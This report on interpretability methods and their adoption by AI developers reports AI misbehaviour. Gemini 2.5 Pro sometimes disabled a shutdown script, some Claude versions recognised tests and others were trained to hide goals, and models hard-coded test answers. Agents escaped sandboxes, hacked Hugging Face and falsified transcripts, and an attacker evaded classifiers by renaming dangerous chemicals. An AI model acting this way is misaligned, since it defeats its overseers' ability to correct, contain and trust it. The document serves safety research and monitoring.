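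A direction found this way may contain more than the idea of a test. If it also contained something to do with good behaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour behind the 8% figure. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. The result showed Anthropic that the 0% figure was too low, but it doesn't mean that Claude was secretly dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that even with the recognition suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

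This is probably the clearest case of a white-box method doing a job that a frontier developer needed done. Nanda's team could not think of a method that it expected to work better. For example, telling Claude in the prompt that the scenario was real might only have made it more suspicious.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

The other example had the opposite result. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer it could control by typing commands, including one to get the next problem. Partway through, it learned that requesting another problem would shut down the computer and leave the rest unfinished. The shutdown script was on the same computer, and Gemini sometimes disabled the script. Models in this experiment sometimes did so even when explicitly asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown.

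Nanda's team investigated whether Gemini was resisting shutdown to preserve itself. The researchers could have searched its activations for a motive, but white-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to a frontier model, so they began by reading its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused because it had instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it could not do both. When the researchers changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time.

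Changing the prompt gave much better evidence than the reasoning alone, which might not have been faithful. A developer with only an API could have run the same experiment.

The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instruction. Nanda's team speculated that models trained for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but the team could not investigate further because the models are closed.

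Nanda's team concludes from the two cases that researchers should try the simplest methods first and use more complicated ones only when those fail. The first attempt worked with Gemini, but prompts and outputs were not enough with Claude, because the behaviour of interest disappeared whenever the model detected a test for it.

### Detecting and steering a known concept

Two cases are too few to show how often each kind of method works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on the same tasks, using two small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family. One of the researchers was Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics.

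They took 500 concepts for each of the four layers they studied and had a language model write passages with and without each concept. Most methods could learn from 144 of these passages per concept. Some of the test passages were meant to mislead the methods. For the Golden Gate Bridge, one might be about a dental bridge.

The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

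For steering, the researchers pushed the model towards a concept while it answered ordinary requests. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it did what the request asked, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes a low rating heavily. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets:

3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

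An answer with a 0 for any of the three gets 0 overall, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to everything.

| Method | Detection, from 0 to 1 | Steering, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a white-box method new in this study | 0.938 | 0.543 |
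| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, picked by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, picked using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting was much better at steering, so a builder who wants a chatbot to mention the Golden Gate Bridge would do better to ask for it in the prompt. The simplest white-box methods were best at detection, but only by a small margin. Even counting words scored 0.914, perhaps because the language model that wrote the passages used telltale words. A probe's main advantage over prompting is that it takes less compute, since prompting requires a second language model to read every conversation.

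The linear probe also shows that detection has little to do with control, since it was among the best methods for finding a concept but one of the worst for steering a model towards it.

SAEs may steer better than their score suggests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels they used for SAE features tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features with the tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball", and in few others, got that label. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though not as well as prompting.

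This result only partly supports steering with SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags. They showed that an SAE can steer towards concepts it represents well, but a builder usually starts with a concept and can't be sure that the SAE has a feature for it. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product. They think it is more valuable in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is accurate.

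### Searching for a hidden goal

An engineer's job is easier when they already know which concept to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 to test whether interpretability can help people find something unexpected. They trained a version of Claude with a hidden goal, then asked teams to work out what it was.

The goal was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, even where those models were wrong. The researchers first trained Claude on made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models supposedly favored, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. A team that noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe still had to work out why Claude had put it there.

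Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). However, Nanda's team points out that the players had training data in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some of the winning solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. A real company might not have such revealing documents.

Four teams and one model are also too few for a comparison of methods, and nobody can replay the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had learned not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.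 The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| A tool that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| A tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A tool that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

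The last three tools are black-box methods. They work because a model that has learned to keep a secret when answering questions may still reveal it in another kind of text. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write a user's message, it often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, and from this the agent guessed that the model favored Anthropic's researchers.

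White-box tools did worse than black-box ones, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group of models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average. In one of their successes, the agent noticed one set of models' hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone, but it did so in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

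Part of the difference came from how well the researchers had packaged each tool. The three winning tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Simpler versions, in which the agent had to write its own prompts, did no better than chat. The agent also failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, and the SAE surfaced features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Engineers might do much the same with an unfamiliar tool.

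### Turning activations into sentences

A more recent white-box method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), puts the evidence into English to make it easier to use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, which encourages the first model to put useful information into its description.

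The researchers measure the reconstruction against a simple guess, which is the average activation for all text:

share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of the simple guess)

If the simple guess has an error of 1 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.3, the description captures 70% of the variation. Anthropic's NLAs captured 60% to 80%.

NLAs helped Anthropic fix at least one ordinary bug. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they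 found training data like this. An engineer could have found this data with a simple search for mismatched languages, but only after suspecting the cause.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests NLAs on the auditing game, with an AI agent as the investigator. Agents with an NLA found the hidden goal only 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the training data, but agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

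Plain search worked better when the right data was available. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they spent most of their time on that data, and an NLA did help them. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game.

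A serious weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can include fabricated claims. While Claude was writing a poem about a rabbit, one description mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the text, but can't check a claim about what the model was considering that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur over many tokens and confirming them by another method.

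The descriptions also take a lot of compute. Each is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean writing 5 million tokens. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, after some preliminary training.

Sometimes a stronger model that reads only the text does better than a method that uses a weaker model's activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age, when a book was written and a student's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. A team with a small model can use a stronger one in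 this way, but Anthropic can't when it audits its most capable model. This may be why white-box methods matter more to frontier developers than to other builders.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that training an NLA for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks, even as its reconstructions improved. In DeepMind's 2024 work on SAEs, too, better reconstruction did not show whether the method was becoming more useful.

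The most discouraging comparison concerns behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to look for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, then changed the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that produces random numbers. It gave the range as 2 to 9 when the answer was 2 to 11, and made mistakes of this kind in 26 of 30 attempts. The function called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made such a mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

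The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict which changes to a prompt would matter. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but connected the two for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

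Karvonen had helped to develop activation oracles, and the other three researchers had helped to develop NLAs, so they had little reason to hope for this result. The result has limits. The tools could only read activations, because an agent that could change them might have been able to run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The researchers also admit that in practice a builder would just change the prompt and see what happened. They estimate that a full investigation costs $1 to $2, which is hard for a white-box method to beat.

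Planted behaviour may be easier for white-box tools to detect because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations. If so, auditing games make these tools look more useful than they would be for the faults that builders usually face.

### False alarms at a million conversations a day

A method that wins a research comparison can still be useless in a product. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

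Correct alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, which is less than 1%. If the company blocked every conversation that set off an alarm, it would block 111 harmless ones for each harmful one.

For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about one in 11,000. The detection scores in AxBench cannot show whether a method is that accurate, because they average over every possible threshold and a product would use only the strictest ones. Wu and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, in which about 1% of the passages contained the concept, and the order of the methods stayed much the same. But harmful conversations in this example are a hundred times rarer than that.

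The company could send the alarms to a second, more thorough detector. If it also caught 90% of the harmful conversations it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 81 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be right. The second detector would check only about 1% of the traffic, so it could be a large language model that would cost too much to run on everything. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a novelist's question about poison that sets off a false alarm in the first might well set one off in the second.

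A white-box method can be useful in this arrangement even if it isn't the most accurate. A probe that is slightly worse than a language model but takes almost no compute to run could do the first round of checks. The two may also make different mistakes, since the probe uses activations and the language model uses text. An NLA would be a poor choice for the first round because it generates hundreds of tokens for every token it examines.

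### Whether chasing scores squeezes out understanding

Some researchers think that comparisons like these will damage the field. A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that interpretability has "two scoreboards", one for understanding how a model works and one for improving some measure of its behaviour. A project can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, researchers who worked out how a network does modular addition learned a lot about the network without making it any better at arithmetic.

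The post accepts that both kinds of success matter but predicts that the second will crowd out the first, because a score is easier to show to other people. White-box research takes extra work, and if it has to compete with prompting from the start, only the projects that happen to beat prompting will survive. The post gives NLAs as an example of the result. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, so an NLA may be useful without explaining much about how the model works.

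A researcher who commented on DeepMind's account defended curiosity much as David Bau does. The researcher argued that Newton and Darwin would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years.

Nanda's team had anticipated much of this, and replies that a task can measure understanding directly. In the auditing game, for example, a team wins by working out what is going on inside a model. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict what will happen when they change the model or its input, then making the change. If the prediction fails, the explanation was probably wrong, however satisfying it seemed. Nanda's team thinks researchers easily fool themselves without such checks, and offers its own year with SAEs as the main evidence.

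It also lets researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They can then choose a task that suits what they found and use it to test whether they have found anything real. The team says it would welcome a very complicated method, or even a return to ambitious reverse-engineering, if someone showed that it worked on a task that matters.

The reply is convincing about explanations that are ready to test, but weaker about ideas that need years of work before they can be tested. The team concedes that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work. Its members disagree about how much of this work the field should do, but they agree that some researchers should pursue it. They also suspect that too many already do because they enjoy it.

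## Where builders have adopted interpretability since 2025

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was now concentrating more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years, the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier.

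Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and to predict how training will affect later models. A model's written reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve.

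Anthropic still uses white-box monitoring as a backup. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcement, reports that Anthropic does not consider the method reliable enough to be a main defence, but finds it can help catch problems that black-box monitoring might miss.

### Audits of new Claude models

For each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of part of the card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic's researchers used white-box methods to study early versions of the model.

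One task was to look for bad behaviour in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. An automated system flagged transcripts in which an SAE feature's activity was at or above the 99th percentile. For a single feature, that would leave about 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts to examine. The flagged transcripts included cases of manipulation and of bypassing security controls. In one transcript, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature, so it does not show that Claude felt guilty.

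An SAE suits this job because the researchers could not know in advance everything that might go wrong in training. When they investigated destructive actions, such as an agent deleting something it should have kept, they already knew what they were looking for, and they used directions that represent emotions. They found these directions by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters with different feelings.

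Over the five actions before a destructive one, activation along the positive-emotion directions rose from 0.25 to 0.6 on a scale that measures differences in standard deviations, while activation for negative emotions fell. The researchers then steered the model to test whether the link was causal. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common and steering towards negative ones made them rarer, which someone reading only the transcripts would be unlikely to guess.

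The researchers also used a model that describes activations in words, much like an NLA. In about 6.5% of the turns in Anthropic's audits, the descriptions indicated that Mythos Preview was treating the situation as a safety test, although it had not written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same kind of unspoken awareness with NLAs when they helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and they checked their findings with other methods.

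All this work supplemented the reading of transcripts. Anthropic had a strong reason to do it, because its ordinary tests had already given a misleading result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a feature's effect can change as training continues, so findings from an early version may not apply to the model that customers use.

### Probes in Gemini

Builders have taken probes further into production than any other white-box method, and now run them on live conversations. Google wanted to detect people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Training Gemini to refuse was not reliable enough, and having an equally capable language model check every conversation could double the cost.

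The simplest kind of probe was cheap but failed on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests in very long prompts made up mostly of ordinary computer code, and a linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of them. Suppose a request takes up 1,000 tokens with a score of 2 each, and the other 899,000 tokens score −1:

((1,000 × 2) + (899,000 × −1)) ÷ 900,000 ≈ −0.997

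A harmless prompt would score −1, so the attack is very hard to detect. The team's chosen probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here would be 2 however much code surrounded the request. This probe needed training only on short prompts. An older design did about as well when trained on long prompts, but that took 22 times the resources.

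The table compares probes with language models that Google DeepMind instructed to do the same job. In the overall error, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

| Method | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
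| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18% | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Chosen probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than the chosen probe, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The team got the best results by using both, with two thresholds on the probe's score. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system would let through a prompt that scored 0.05, flag one that scored 0.97, and send one that scored 0.55 to Flash to decide.

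When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combined error was lower than for either method alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The exact ranking of these combinations is uncertain, but the saving is so large that this hardly affects the case for using a probe.

The error rates come from test prompts, and Google's live traffic may be easier or harder to judge. An attacker could also keep rewording a request until it got through. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

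### Anthropic's two-stage check

Anthropic adopted probes to improve a system that already worked. In 2025 it introduced classifiers, separate models that read users' messages and Claude's answers, to block help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But they increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse 0.38% more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

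Attackers also found a weakness in the classifiers, which judged questions and answers separately. An attacker could tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the answer would look innocent by itself. Anthropic built a new classifier that read the question and answer together. Successful attacks fell by more than half, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power.

The company then tried to keep this protection without using so much extra computing on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that having a small classifier check every exchange, and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier, cut the extra computing by a factor of 5.4. Adding linear probes brought the total reduction to a factor of 40. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that a linear probe, with almost no extra computing, could match a separate classifier 2% of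 the size of the monitored model.

In the final system, a linear probe checks all traffic. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges for a closer look, according to UNU's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. A classifier then reads the flagged exchanges, and the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. If both use a scale from 0 to 1, and an exchange scores 0.9 on the probe and 0.4 on the classifier, the result is:

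(0.55 × 0.9) + (0.45 × 0.4) = 0.675

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block this exchange, although the classifier alone would have allowed it.

The probe would send about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the classifier. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 in a million. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

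Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for many different requests. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but the refusal rate comes from real traffic, which makes it more convincing than a laboratory result.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, since an attacker can control the words in a prompt more easily than the activations they produce. Google's results only partly support this. The chosen Gemini probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when a language model disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed twice as many as Flash. The two methods seem to have different weaknesses, which supports combining them more than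 it supports relying on the probe alone.

### OpenAI after the summer's security breaches

OpenAI turned to outside interpretability researchers after a serious failure in July 2026. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test there escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

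The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These were hard to trust fully because the agents had looked for ways to alter them, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions activations or interpretability. METR could not run the main model again to study it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

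The incident shows why someone might want evidence from inside a model, but it also supports simpler methods. OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system, if it had been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. White-box monitoring might have done no better. Nanda's team warned in 2025 that most interpretability techniques struggle with large models doing long, complicated tasks like the ones these agents were doing.

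While OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI did not buy Goodfire, but in November made it one of four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the others as Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

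Of the four assignments, only Goodfire's is clearly about white-box methods. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs and find the causes of problems. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, it is weak as independent oversight but good evidence that OpenAI's researchers expect to use what Goodfire finds.

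The other assessors will rely more on what models write and do. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods for controlling them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

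Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems. Its staff will have access to raw chains of thought, past transcripts and at least one unreleased model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not list activations among the things they can examine. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and can say publicly if OpenAI refuses a request for access, but it cannot publish results about unreleased models.

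Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's work was due to begin in early December, so it is too soon to know whether these arrangements will change how OpenAI builds its models.

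### Barclays and other companies

Public examples from outside the AI industry are hard to find. The clearest is Barclays, the British bank. In October 2026, two of its quantitative analysts, Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, discussed on a Risk.net podcast their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*).

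This is likely to happen at a bank, because supervisors already expect banks to question their models. Barclays would need to run an open-weight model or one of its own, since the method requires access to the model's internals.

One podcast is little evidence of adoption, though, because analysts can develop and even publish a method long before their employer depends on it. Rakuten's adoption is also uncertain, since it may have put Goodfire's Ember service into a product or only tried it.

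### What prompted the changes

All the companies except Barclays and Rakuten turned to white-box methods when something they already relied on became too expensive or was no longer good enough.

| Case | What the company relied on before | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Probes in Gemini | Training the model to refuse | Growing danger of misuse, and the cost of checking every conversation with a language model |
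| Anthropic's classifiers | Separate models that read the text | New kinds of jailbreak, and high computing costs |
| Anthropic's audits | Tests, outputs and written reasoning | Real misbehaviour, and models that could recognise tests |
| OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire | Mainly tests and written reasoning | Probably the security breaches of summer 2026 |

This fits the view that builders ignore interpretability until they need it. By 2025, Google's and Anthropic's models could give real help to attackers, and the companies needed a way to check an enormous number of conversations. Lack of access cannot explain the timing, because their staff could always read their own models' activations. The basic method was not new either, since researchers introduced linear probes in 2016.

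Cost then affected which method they chose. The Gemini probe is close to the test proposed earlier, which was to make a method cheaper without making it better than the baseline. By itself, the chosen probe was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet probes still went into the product. The saving made them worth adopting because the company had to monitor conversations anyway. A builder with no reason to monitor conversations would have gained nothing from it.

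The two explanations based on beliefs fit these cases less well. Google and Anthropic had employed interpretability researchers for years, so they are very unlikely to have thought that the problem was already solved or that studying it was pointless. Their researchers found practical uses for interpretability while becoming less ambitious about understanding whole models. OpenAI's case is less certain. Altman's interest in Nick Cammarata's work on readable neurons could mean that a promising result changed his mind about what was possible, as the "cannot be done" explanation predicts. But OpenAI was dealing with the breaches at the same time, and either that work or the breaches could have led it to Goodfire.

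These cases also give too favourable a picture of interpretability as a whole. Most come from the companies' own reports, and a company that tried a probe and abandoned it would have little reason to say so. The people involved are unusual in that most are interpretability specialists with full access to a model, and they work for companies that can spread the cost of a probe over millions of conversations.

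Most teams that build products on these models will barely notice the change. Suppose students using a company's Claude-based chemistry tutor ask 10,000 harmless questions. At the rates Anthropic reports, the old classifiers would have caused about 38 extra refusals, while the new system would refuse about 5 questions. The company would benefit from the probe but could not inspect or retrain it.
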